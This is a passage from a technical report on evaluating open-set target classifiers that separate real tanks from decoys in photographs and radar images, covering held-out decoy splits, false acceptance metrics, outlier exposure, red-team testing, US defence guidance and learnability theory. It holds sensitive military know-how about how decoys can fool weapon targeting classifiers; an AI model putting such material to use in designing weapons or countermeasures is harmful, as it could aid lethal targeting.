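Some tests are too easy. Bisgin and colleagues complain that many researchers use small collections of digits or tiny photographs, and that some use random noise as the unknown. Rejecting a handwritten digit is little evidence that a classifier can reject a plywood tank. Missile defence has had a similar problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, recounts that in two early fly-by tests an interceptor couldn't distinguish some objects from the mock warhead, and that later intercept tests used decoys that were easy to tell apart from it. The group had already objected, in *Decoys and Discrimination In Test IFT-8* (2002), that the defence knew in detail beforehand how every object would look to its sensors, which makes this a test on known negatives.

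Testers can also spoil a set of held-out types by using it to choose the threshold, as Flynn and colleagues did. Bisgin and colleagues tuned their methods on known and negative classes and kept the unknowns for the final test. They suspect that, for one method, the settings tuned on negatives worked poorly on the unknowns. The result should include that loss in performance, because a user in the field would experience it too. A careful test therefore needs separate decoy types for training, tuning and scoring.

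### Splits by type, maker, site and date

| Split | What stays out of training | What a good score makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| By type | All images of some decoy types | Memory of particular decoys |
| By maker or family | Everything from one maker, or built in one way | Reliance on shared fabric, seams or frames |
| By site | All images from some places | Reliance on the background |
| By date | All images from a later collection | Reliance on season, weather or sensor settings |

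A split by type is too lenient when the types are closely related. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) sorts its 40 types of vehicle into 21 subclasses and 4 classes. Holding out one type of car leaves the network with a dozen others to learn from, so holding out every car is a harder test. Decoys can be closely related too, since one company might make an inflatable tank and an inflatable missile launcher from the same fabric. A classifier trained to reject the tank might reject the launcher because of the fabric, then accept a wooden decoy launcher as real.

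The test also needs held-out versions of real targets. Otherwise a classifier could do well by rejecting everything unfamiliar, including a T-72 with different equipment on its hull. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) runs a small test of this kind, using the different versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle in MSTAR. A classifier that discriminates should accept the new T-72 and reject the new decoy.

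Changing one condition at a time helps show what caused a drop in accuracy. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) describes a radar dataset collected in March and July 2022. It includes a test across dates at the same viewing angle, so a drop in accuracy there can't come from the angle. A change of site alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Shaya's network fell from 97 percent accuracy in familiar scenes to 23 percent in new ones. Date, angle and site all change together in the field, so the last test should combine them.

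### Correct identifications at a fixed false acceptance rate

Bisgin and colleagues score a classifier with two rates, both of which depend on the threshold θ:

- correct classification rate = target images whose top class is correct and scores at least θ / all target images
- false acceptance rate = non-target images on which any target class scores at least θ / all non-target images

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 target images correctly, but only 700 of those score above θ. Its correct classification rate is 70 percent. A tank labeled as a howitzer doesn't count toward this rate, however high its score. To compare methods, testers set θ separately for each so that all have the same false acceptance rate, such as one in 1,000, and then compare their correct classification rates.

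AUROC can rank the methods differently. The table compares two ways of rejecting unknown classes in the dog test, both applied to a network trained with the entropic loss:

| Measure | Threshold on top logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Correct classification at 10% false acceptance | 67% | 67% |
| At 1% | 50% | 59% |
| At 0.1% | 21% | 36% |

The logit threshold has the higher AUROC, but OpenMax correctly identifies far more dogs at the strictest setting. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of targets accepted against the share of non-targets accepted, from 0 to 100 percent. The stretch below 0.1 percent false acceptance is a thousandth of the curve's width, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area. A method could fail completely there and still have an excellent AUROC. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier names an accepted target correctly.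 Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" its use for open-set classification.

A low false acceptance rate matters because non-targets are so common. Wise and colleagues collected about 1,160 target-like chips from empty scenes. On those chips, a classifier with a 10 percent false acceptance rate would report about 116 targets that weren't there, while one with a 0.1 percent rate would report about one.

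Some methods can't reach such a low rate because they give too many non-targets a probability of practically 1. The measure also has a weakness, because testers find θ by looking at the non-targets in the test. They should also use the tuning types to fix a threshold in advance, and report how many held-out decoys score above it.

### Confident mistakes on look-alikes

An average over all unknowns can hide the errors an operator is most likely to act on. The bird test in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* used 100 known species and 100 unknown ones. The false acceptance rate was 16 percent overall but 44 percent when the classifier was at least 90 percent confident.

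The rates of 0.163 and 0.442 are the same mistakes divided by different totals. The classifier rejected more than half of the images to which it gave a top probability of at least 90 percent, so its threshold must have been above 90 percent, and every image it accepted was in this confident group. Dividing 0.163 by 0.442 therefore gives the share of images of unseen species about which the classifier was at least 90 percent confident, roughly 37 percent. The strict threshold rejected many of these images, but it also rejected 24 percent of the known birds.

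A better image model didn't solve the problem. In a similar test on types of aircraft, replacing an older network with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft correctly identified and accepted from 10 to 50 percent. But among unknown aircraft that got at least 90 percent confidence, the share accepted also rose, from 48 to 87 percent.

The same work proposes a remedy, EGUR-A, which checks whether an image has enough in common with the training images of the predicted class. The checks include how close the nearest examples are and whether another class is almost as close. The weakest result sets the score, which EGUR-A combines with a measure of how well the image fits the known data as a whole. It uses no unknown images for tuning.

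When both methods rejected 41 percent of known birds, EGUR-A accepted 20 percent of the confident unknowns, compared with 26 percent for the ordinary threshold. On aircraft, EGUR-A accepted 7 percent and the ordinary threshold 33 percent, but both methods rejected 70 percent of the known aircraft, which few users could tolerate.

### The sample size is the number of types

Testing a classifier on a thousand pictures of one decoy shows how it treats that decoy, but gives almost no evidence of how it would treat another design. Bray and Erteza's 274 bulldozer images, for example, are a sample of only one design.

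Suppose that a fraction p of all decoy types would get past the classifier. The chance that n types drawn at random are all rejected is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three held-out types, all rejected, p could still be as high as 63 percent. With twenty types, all rejected, the bound is 14 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent takes 59 types. If one of the twenty is accepted, the bound rises to about 22 percent. Treating 300 images of each of three types as 900 independent trials would give a bound of 0.3 percent, which is far too optimistic.

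The calculation assumes that testers can say whether the classifier rejects a type, so they need a rule such as "it rejects at least 95 percent of the type's images". It also assumes that the types are drawn at random, but researchers usually test on whatever vehicles they can place in front of a sensor, and there is no catalogue of all possible decoys to draw from. The reliability of even the 63 percent figure therefore depends on how the types were chosen.

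### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An enemy chooses decoys deliberately. If 14 percent of possible designs would pass, the enemy needs to find only one and build it in large numbers, so the useful measurement is how much work it takes to find one.

To measure this, testers freeze the classifier and bring in a red team to play the adversary. The red team shows the classifier decoys, studies which ones it accepts, builds new ones that copy whatever worked, and tries again. The testers record the time, cost and number of attempts it takes to get a decoy accepted. They also run real vehicles through the same conditions to check that the classifier isn't keeping decoys out by rejecting everything.

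If a coat of paint or a moved seam is enough to make a decoy fool the classifier, the classifier had probably memorised the old decoys. If the red team has to add engine heat, steel and working tracks, the classifier is relying on features that are expensive to fake. Developers can then train on the decoys that got through, but those become known negatives, so the next round needs new decoys.

US guidance requires parts of this. Keeping test data from developers is an established idea in target recognition. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* describes a sequestered portion that the government uses for its own assessment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires that the independent test set share no "instance" with the training data and include some out-of-distribution examples. New photographs of familiar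 decoys would satisfy the first requirement, and the manual doesn't define how different the out-of-distribution examples have to be.

The manual also requires live-fire testing to include "evasion", which it defines broadly enough to cover a decoy built to fool the classifier. It doesn't specify the form of the test, so testers could comply either by having a red team redesign its decoys after each round or by using a single fixed set of tricks.

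The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to check that the training and test portions of the data are "statistically similar". This is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but holding out a family of decoys deliberately makes the two portions differ. However, the guidebook also lists adversaries' responses among the reasons performance falls over time, and recommends red teaming to find worst-case behaviour when testers can't examine the model directly.

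The closest thing to a full adaptive test is SABER, a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, so the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. SABER is planned to run for about two years in four stages, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

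DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes field exercises of at least seven days in which a red team attacks autonomous ground vehicles and drones. The team learns from each exercise, and DARPA varies how much the team knows about the system, from full access to almost none. The team's tools include printed patches placed in the scene, as well as cyber and electronic attacks. SABER does not specifically test tank classifiers, and improving the vehicles' defences is outside its scope, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' operators.

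## Does rejection carry over to types never seen in training?

Whether rejection carries over depends mostly on how much the unseen types resemble the targets. Training on non-targets helps a classifier reject unfamiliar objects that look nothing like a tank, but it helps much less with unfamiliar objects that closely resemble one, as decoys are designed to.

### Three tests on photographs

Palechor and colleagues built three tests from ImageNet, and Bisgin and colleagues later tried fifteen combinations of training and rejection methods on each. The known classes play the part of targets:

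| Test | Known classes | Known negatives | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes of non-animals |
| Hunting dogs | 30 hunting breeds | 31 other hunting breeds | 55 other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | 151 classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same groups | 164 classes from the same groups |

The held-out types are least like the known classes in the dog test. In the hunting-dog test they share fur with the known classes, and in the mixed test they come from the same broad groups. Every class has 50 test images, none of which were used in training.

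The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Both teams trained it for 120 passes over the data, once without negatives, once with a reject class and once with the entropic open-set loss, which rewards equal probabilities on every negative. With a threshold on the top probability, Bisgin and colleagues got these AUROC values:

| Test | Non-targets | No negatives | Reject class | Entropic loss |
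|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Known negatives | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Dogs | Held-out types | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Hunting dogs | Known negatives | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hunting dogs | Held-out types | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Mixed | Known negatives | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Mixed | Held-out types | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The gains are easier to compare using 1 minus AUROC, the chance that a random non-target outscores a random target. In the dog test, the entropic loss cut this error rate by 97 percent for known negatives and 71 percent for held-out types. The corresponding cuts were 72 and 20 percent in the hunting-dog test and 67 and 17 percent in the mixed test. The reject class cut the error rate for held-out types by only about 5 percent in two of the tests and slightly increased it in the hunting-dog test.

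In all three tests, the network trained without negatives rejected held-out types better than the negative classes, while the network trained with the entropic loss rejected the negative classes better. One would expect this reversal if the second network had mainly learned to recognise its negatives.

The hunting-dog result is the most discouraging because the training looks ideal. The negatives were other hunting dogs, which resembled the 30 known breeds more closely than the held-out animals did. Yet the network apparently learned a tight boundary only on the sides where it had seen negatives, so it did not reliably reject other animals. A classifier trained on one very realistic decoy could have the same gap and accept a cruder decoy that differs from a real tank in some other way.

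Part of the difference between the two training methods may come from how they weight the images. Bisgin and colleagues gave the whole reject class the same total weight as one known class. In the hunting-dog test, the nearly 32,000 negative training images therefore received about 3 percent of the weight. The entropic loss weighted every image equally, so the same negatives received 52 percent. Palechor and colleagues suspected that their weighting was too drastic and that giving negatives more weight might improve the reject class.

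Chance also affects these results, so a lead of a few percentage points shouldn't count for much. At 10 percent false acceptance on held-out animals, the 2022 reject-class network correctly identified 34 percent of hunting dogs, while the 2024 one, trained with almost the same recipe, identified 40 percent. The network without negatives identified 44 percent and the entropic one 48 percent. By the same measure, the gain was far larger on known negatives, where the entropic loss raised correct identifications from 34 to 61 percent.

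Bisgin and colleagues recommend the entropic loss with real negatives when developers know which non-targets are likely to appear. When developers don't know, they suggest making artificial negatives, for example by blending known classes, and perhaps adding a step such as OpenMax after training. But where known and unknown classes were similar, no technique gave a reasonable improvement over a plain threshold on an ordinary network. Palechor and colleagues had already concluded from the two harder tests that neither training method was ready for real-world use. A military developer therefore has good reason to collect pictures of the decoys an enemy already uses, but little reason to expect them to help with the next design.

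### Training on ships, testing on vehicles

Inkawhich (2023) ran a similar comparison on radar images at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. The aim was to build a classifier from very few labelled images, a common constraint with foreign military equipment.

A network first learned general radar features from about 100,000 unlabelled chips. It learned to give similar features to two altered copies of the same chip and different features to different chips. About 90 percent of the chips showed ships or ship-like objects, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. Inkawhich then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it, using between 1 and 25 labelled images of each of seven MSTAR vehicle types and leaving the other three types out of training. The results are averages over 250 runs with random choices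 of types and images.

One version of the small classifier trained only on the labelled vehicles. The other used outlier exposure, with the 100,000 chips from the first stage as outliers. With 25 labelled images per type, the AUROC values were:

| Unfamiliar input | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Simulated vehicles, road background | 0.683 | 0.973 |
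| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 0.612 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles, grass background | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |

Outlier exposure removed about 95 percent of the ranking errors on digits but only 13 percent of those on held-out vehicles. Reporting only the first five rows would make the problem look solved.

The gains on digits and noise are large partly because performance was so poor to begin with. An AUROC of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen real vehicle 78 percent of the time. Inkawhich calls this behaviour surprising and leaves it for later study. Fixing it is worthwhile, because a classifier should not be more confident about noise than about tanks, but it is largely a separate problem from telling similar vehicles apart.

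The results on simulated vehicles look more relevant, but they are hard to interpret. The outlier chips came from eight public collections, one of which, CVDome, consists of simulated radar data of civilian vehicles. The classifier may therefore have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks simulated. The experiment can't distinguish this from learning vehicle shapes, because outliers helped least on the held-out vehicles that were actually measured by radar.

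Adding labelled images of the targets helped more than adding outliers. Without any outliers, going from 10 to 25 labelled images per type raised the AUROC on held-out vehicles from 0.70 to 0.82. Adding 100,000 outlier chips never raised it by more than 0.06. In this experiment, the classifier got better at rejecting unfamiliar vehicles mainly by learning more about the targets, which is closer to discrimination than to memorizing fakes. Shaya's result with the blanked-out chips is a reason for caution, though, because part of what a network learns about an MSTAR vehicle comes from the ground around it.

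The 0.84 figure also comes from favourable conditions, with test images taken at nearly the same angle as the training images. At a much steeper angle, the scores of real targets overlapped heavily with those of the held-out vehicles.

### Why distant outliers help so little

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) looked for the reason using four collections of photographs, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each had 90 to 200 known types and 12 to 55 held-out types. The outliers came from a large set of web images, from which the team removed 491,000 pictures of these four subjects to keep information about the test out of training.

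Ordinary outlier exposure worked very well on distant unknowns, such as a butterfly shown to a classifier of cars. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images, it raised the share of these unknowns rejected from between 69 and 88 percent to between 93 and 100 percent. On held-out types from the same collection, it made rejection slightly worse in all four cases. The table gives the percentage of those held-out images rejected, averaged over three random choices of held-out types:

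| Collection | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Mixture outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21 | 20 | 29 |
| Cars | 56 | 52 | 69 |
| Butterflies | 33 | 31 | 40 |
| Birds | 22 | 21 | 27 |

To see why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features that an ordinary network computes for each group of images. The web outliers surrounded the distant unknowns, so training the network to give low confidence on the outliers also lowered its confidence on the unknowns. The held-out types spread over a much wider area, and many lay close to the known types or among them. Few outliers fell there, so the training had little effect on the network's outputs for those images.

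This fits the other results. Inkawhich's classifier, trained with ships as negatives, learned to reject digits but not an unfamiliar armoured vehicle, because ships are so unlike tanks. Negatives that resemble the targets work better, as the ImageNet results with the entropic loss showed, but they seem to help the classifier reject only types similar to themselves.

The proposed remedy fills in the area between targets and outliers with blended images. Training takes an image of a known type and an outlier, and combines them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. It can do this by fading one image into the other or by pasting a piece of one over the other. The desired output is blended in the same proportions:

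desired probabilities = λ × (1 for the known type, 0 for the rest) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every type)

Suppose a classifier has K = 3 known vehicle types and an image is half tank and half shed. The desired probability of "tank" is then 0.5 + 0.5/3, or 0.67, and the other two classes get 0.17 each. If the image is nine-tenths tank, the desired probability of "tank" is 0.93. The network learns to lose confidence gradually as an image becomes less like a target, whereas ordinary outlier exposure gives it examples only of the two extremes.

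The table shows results for the pasting version, which rejected between 4 and 13 percentage points more of the held-out images than ordinary training. It also raised accuracy on the known types by about one point on average, whereas outlier exposure lowered it slightly. Blending only known images gave a smaller gain on held-out types, so some of the improvement comes from blending itself rather than from the outliers.

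Even so, the improved classifier accepted about 70 percent of the images of unseen aircraft types. A blend of a tank and a shed also isn't much like a decoy. A classifier that has learned from pasted images to lose confidence when something covers part of a tank may also do so in the field when a real tank stands partly behind a wall. Researchers could test this on civilian vehicles with *ATRNet-STAR*, since buildings and trees partly hide the vehicles in some of its scenes.

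Another way to get closer negatives is to alter the outliers so that the classifier gets them wrong. *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021) calls this adversarial outlier exposure. An adversarial change is a small alteration of the pixels, calculated to worsen the classifier's answer as much as possible. The classifier should give an outlier equal probabilities, so the adversarial change is one that makes it confident. Training then includes the altered outlier and again rewards equal probabilities. The classifier thus learns to avoid confident answers both on the outlier and on the slightly altered versions most likely to produce them.

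The team tested this method on SAMPLE and reported that it nearly doubled the detection of unknown inputs in key settings. Detection can't exceed 100 percent, so the baseline rate in those settings can't have been much above 50 percent. *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (Inkawhich, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, adds that the method helped with unknowns at various levels of similarity to the targets and could even raise accuracy on known vehicles. Unknowns that resemble the targets remain the hard case. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the radar study, cite that study for the point that such inputs can have almost the same features as the known classes.

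The pixel changes are mathematically convenient, but decoy builders are not limited to them. Replacing a fabric turret with a wooden one, for example, alters the radar echo in a way that a small change to a ship image is unlikely to reproduce.

### Is a better ordinary classifier enough?

If negatives carry over so poorly, developers might do better to drop them and improve the classifier itself. Vaze and colleagues made this case in a 2022 paper, *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* They argued that classifiers that are better at naming known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones, and that a threshold on the top logit, the raw score before softmax, is then hard to outperform.

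The results of Bisgin and colleagues support this more than their own discussion does, at least if one goes by AUROC. These are the values on held-out types:

| Test | No negatives, top probability | Entropic loss, top probability | No negatives, top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hunting dogs | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Switching from the probability to the logit takes no extra work and no pictures of non-targets, but it improved rejection of held-out types at least as much as training on tens of thousands of negatives did. In the hunting-dog test, adding negatives to a classifier that already used the logit lowered the AUROC on held-out types from 0.85 to 0.83 with the entropic loss and to 0.82 with a reject class.

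Bisgin and colleagues reply, with some justification, that AUROC is misleading here. At 1 percent false acceptance on held-out types, the entropic network with a probability threshold correctly identified 29 percent of the known images in the mixed test, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary network with a logit threshold. In the dog test, the entropic loss followed by OpenMax also beat the ordinary network, 59 percent to 50. In the hunting-dog test, the ordinary network beat the entropic one, 28 percent to 23. Negatives can therefore still help at the strict settings a weapon would need, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary from test to test.

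The length of training can matter as much as the choice of loss. Palechor and colleagues also evaluated each network at the point where its validation score was highest. In the dog test, the ordinary network reached this point after 20 of the planned 120 passes. At 1 percent false acceptance, it then correctly identified 54 percent of the dogs, up from 33 percent after full training and about the same as the entropic network at its own best point. Its accuracy with no rejection fell by only one percentage point. However, this method still needed images of negatives to calculate the validation score. In the hunting-dog test, stopping early made the ordinary network worse.

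A better classifier can be worse at rejecting. This happened when Cuellar and colleagues switched to larger networks, and DINOv2 had a similar problem with the unknown aircraft it was confident about.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that uncertainty between classes and distance from the training data are both poor measures of whether an object belongs to any of the trained classes. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, so it may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have one of those features. According to the paper, neither larger models nor outlier exposure solves this problem.

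Training on decoys can teach a network to use features it might otherwise ignore, such as the seams of an inflatable hull. This is the best argument for using negatives despite the weak results, but learning to detect seams helps reject other decoys only if they have seams too.

### Newer radar tests and larger models

Radar research since 2024 hasn't settled whether rejection carries over to unseen types, partly because of how the methods are tested. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) notes that conventional experiments rely on carefully prepared images such as MSTAR's, on which modern methods are close to perfect. Open-set studies commonly split MSTAR's ten vehicle types into known and unknown. With so few types, results can depend heavily on which ones are left out. For instance, if the T-72 is a target, rejecting the T-62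 is likely to be harder than rejecting a truck.

Other tests use unknowns that differ too much from the known targets. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) includes 7,200 photographs of small objects, converted to 64-by-64-pixel greyscale to match the radar chips, and 7,200 images of random noise. It also includes radar images of two familiar vehicle types taken from a much higher angle, which a good classifier should accept. These sets can expose serious faults, like the one Inkawhich found with digits, but a classifier could handle all of them correctly and still accept every unfamiliar tank.

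Gao, Huang and colleagues propose a single framework for naming known radar targets and rejecting unfamiliar ones. They say existing methods struggle to draw clear boundaries between categories, and that new categories keep appearing that the available datasets don't cover well. *ATRNet-STAR* is a partial solution because it has similar numbers of images for each of its 40 vehicle types. Researchers could train on 20 types as targets and 10 as known negatives, then test on the 10 unseen types. But all 40 are civilian, so this would only measure whether rejection carries over between cars, vans and trucks.

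Large pretrained models make it harder to say which types are "unseen". Zhang and colleagues removed birds, cars, butterflies and aircraft from their outliers, but their network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many of the same kinds of object, so it had probably already been trained on objects similar to the held-out types. This affects every method in the comparison equally, so the ranking should hold, but the absolute figures may be too good.

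The problem is greater for vision-language models, which are trained on enormous collections of images and text. The training data may well include news photographs of inflatable tanks with captions explaining what they are. The model could then reject an inflatable tank without any decoy training by its user. That would be useful in practice, but it would be weak evidence of transfer because the decoy wasn't new to the model. A proper test would need a decoy design that first appeared after the developers finished collecting the training data. The problem is somewhat smaller for radar, because the web has far fewer radar images of decoys than photographs.

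### What transfer between decoys would look like

None of the experiments by Palechor and colleagues, Bisgin and colleagues, Inkawhich or Zhang and colleagues included a decoy. Their held-out types were real animals, objects and vehicles, so the results show how far rejection carries over between things that nobody designed to deceive a classifier. Decoys could be easier to reject if most of them share a flaw such as a missing engine or a thin skin, or harder because their makers copy the features that people and software use to recognise real targets.

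Measuring transfer directly would take at least two decoy designs, the real vehicle that both imitate, and three versions of the same classifier. The first version trains only on real vehicles. The second also trains on an inflatable decoy. The third gets the same number of images of ordinary trucks in place of the decoy. The testers set each threshold to accept, say, 95 percent of new images of real vehicles, and then show all three versions a wooden decoy. With invented numbers, the result might be:

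| Extra training images | Inflatable decoys rejected | Wooden decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Inflatable decoys | 95% | 55% |
| Ordinary trucks | 50% | 50% |

In this example, training on the inflatable decoy raised rejection of the wooden one by 15 percentage points, but training on trucks alone raised it by 10, so only 5 points came from what the two decoys have in common. Without the third version for comparison, a developer would credit the decoy pictures with all 15 points, three times their real effect.

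The two designs have to differ in construction. A second copy of the same inflatable would be a much easier test, though not a trivial one, because objects of the same type vary. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) measured the effect of this variation for real vehicles in MSTAR. Its best network correctly classified 96 percent of test images when the individual vehicle had appeared in training, and 90 percent when the image showed another vehicle of the same type. A drop of only six points on a new copy of a familiar decoy would be a good result for a decoy classifier, but it wouldn't show that the classifier could handle a new design.

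Testers should also repeat the experiment with the training and test types swapped, because transfer needn't be symmetrical, as Dhamija and colleagues found with letters and photographs. Training on a realistic decoy with a metal hull and a heater might help a classifier reject a crude inflatable, even if training on the inflatable doesn't help it reject the metal decoy. If so, developers with a limited budget should photograph the most realistic decoys first. They shouldn't rely on this, however, because training on close negatives in the hunting-dog test did little to help the classifier reject animals that should have been easier.

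If rejection transfers poorly to unseen types, it becomes more important to retrain quickly when new ones appear. Inkawhich's thesis describes a system that collects unfamiliar images during use and retrains on them, and reports that a small number of collected samples quickly improved detection. An army could use this approach to train its classifier to reject a new decoy soon after it first appears, provided that someone or something recognises the first few as fakes.

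## Can one "not a target" class cover everything else on a battlefield?

A single reject class can cover a stable set of non-targets that developers have surveyed, such as the trees, sheds and trucks of one region. It can't, in general, cover everything else on a battlefield. Classifiers trained with a reject class are poor at rejecting unseen types that resemble the targets, and theory helps explain why.

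Images of one model of tank vary with angle, distance and weather, but they form a fairly compact group because they all show the same machine. Non-targets share only the fact that they aren't targets. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), quote a line adapted from Tolstoy: "each negative example is negative in its own way". Dhamija and colleagues assume that there are infinitely many types of object and that the classifier knows a finite number of them, so infinitely many remain however many negatives the developers add.

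In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier with keyboards and porcupines as its known classes and cups and skyscrapers in its reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that an "anything else" class works only if its examples share some structure and represent the inputs the classifier will later receive. A target classifier may likewise fail to reject an inflatable tank, because the decoy is closer to a target than to most negatives.

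### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a classifier accepts without having seen a target nearby. They call it open space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts input x as a target and 0 if it doesn't. S is a large ball that contains all the training images of the target, and O is the part of S far from those images. The result is the share of the accepted space that lies far from any known target. It penalises a classifier for labelling inputs there "tank", even if no negative training example shows that the label is wrong.

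Ordinary training minimises only the errors on the training data, R_E. Scheirer and colleagues add the open space risk, R_O, and minimise R_O + λ × R_E, where λ sets the balance between the two. R_E is still needed because without it a classifier could keep its open space risk low by accepting almost nothing.

### Why a reject output can leave a target region open

Suppose a network reduces each image to two features, a and b, and its last layer is linear. It gives "tank" a score of 2a, "troop carrier" a score of 2b and "not a target" a constant score of 6. Softmax then gives these results:

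| Input | a, b | Tank score | Carrier score | Reject score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tank | 5, 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | Tank, 98% |
| Typical carrier | 1, 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | Carrier, 98% |
| Known negative | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Reject, 96% |
| Unfamiliar object | 50, 10 | 100 | 20 | 6 | Tank, almost 100% |

The classifier labels all three training groups correctly. The unfamiliar object is far from all of them, yet the classifier labels it "tank" with more confidence than it does a typical tank. The "tank" region covers every point where a is greater than both 3 and b, so it has no outer edge.

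If all the tank images lie within 1 unit of the point (5, 1), they cover an area of about 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the ball with a square that runs from 0 to 20 on both axes. The classifier accepts an area of 195.5 in that square as "tank", so the open space risk is 0.98. If the square runs to 100 on both axes, the risk is 0.999.

Choosing better weights doesn't solve the problem, because at least one target region must extend without limit. If every target region were bounded and surrounded by the reject region, a long enough line through the tank region would begin and end in the reject region. But linear scores change at a constant rate along a line, so a reject score that is higher than every target score at both ends is also higher everywhere in between. The line then couldn't pass through the tank region after all.

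This proof assumes that features can take any value. Many networks produce only non-negative features, and a classifier with a single reject class could then keep the target region bounded by accepting only short feature vectors as targets. But trained networks tend to produce longer vectors for familiar inputs, as Dhamija and colleagues found when they compared familiar digits with unfamiliar characters. Pixel values also have limits, so in practice the target region is very large rather than infinite. The example still shows how a decoy that exaggerates a tank's features could get a higher tank score than a real tank.

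Open space risk is better for identifying unbounded regions than for comparing bounded ones. With 128 features, a ball whose radius is only 5 percent larger than that of the known targets already has a risk of 0.998, because volume grows so quickly with radius in many dimensions. More importantly, the measure doesn't penalise accepting a decoy whose features lie among those of real tanks. A low open space risk therefore protects against objects that look unlike the targets, but not against good decoys.

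### Do all negatives belong in one region?

Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class forces all non-targets into one region of feature space. With a linear last layer, if a shed and a bus both get the reject label, so does anything that lies between them in feature space. The network therefore has to arrange its features so that no tank lies there. They suggest that this may use up capacity that the network could use for the targets. Their own method lets an unfamiliar object share features with a target if those features are weak.

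The argument shows that a reject class is harder to learn, but not that it must fail. A deep network can rearrange its inputs a great deal before the last layer, and the reject region may be very large. A similar objection applies to the Objectosphere loss, which pushes every negative towards a single point where all features are zero. That point is a better choice because an object that triggers few of the learned features lands near it without special training. A realistic decoy triggers many of them, so it does not land there without such training.

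Li and colleagues found another reason to doubt that one set of features can detect every kind of unknown object. From a network trained on ImageNet, they picked the 32 feature directions that best separated its known classes from one collection of unknown images. Using only those directions improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of others. By analogy, the features that distinguish tanks from sheds may be of little use for distinguishing tanks from inflatables.

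### What a classifier can learn from targets alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending their 2022 paper, asked when a classifier can learn to reject non-targets without seeing any in training. They count the task as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable as the number of target examples grows, at a rate that holds for every case under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider a weaker standard, which sets no fixed limit on the number of examples needed. Their combined results are:

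| Assumption about targets and non-targets | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| They may overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap, but may be arbitrarily close | Not in general |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes, by the weaker standard |
| The same gap, and targets occupy a region of limited size | Yes, by both standards |

An overlap means that the same image could come from a real tank or a decoy, which unsurprisingly causes trouble. The result in the second row is less obvious. Fang and colleagues proved it for families of classifiers with limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks, provided that the family can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many. Garov and Chaudhuri removed the limit on complexity and showed that the task can fail even by the weaker standard.

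In the proof, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and only one number is a non-target. Whatever targets the learner has seen, any other number could be the non-target. If it accepts every unseen number, it risks accepting the non-target, but rejecting them all would mean losing real targets. If half of all inputs are non-targets, no learning rule can keep its expected error below 25 percent in every case.

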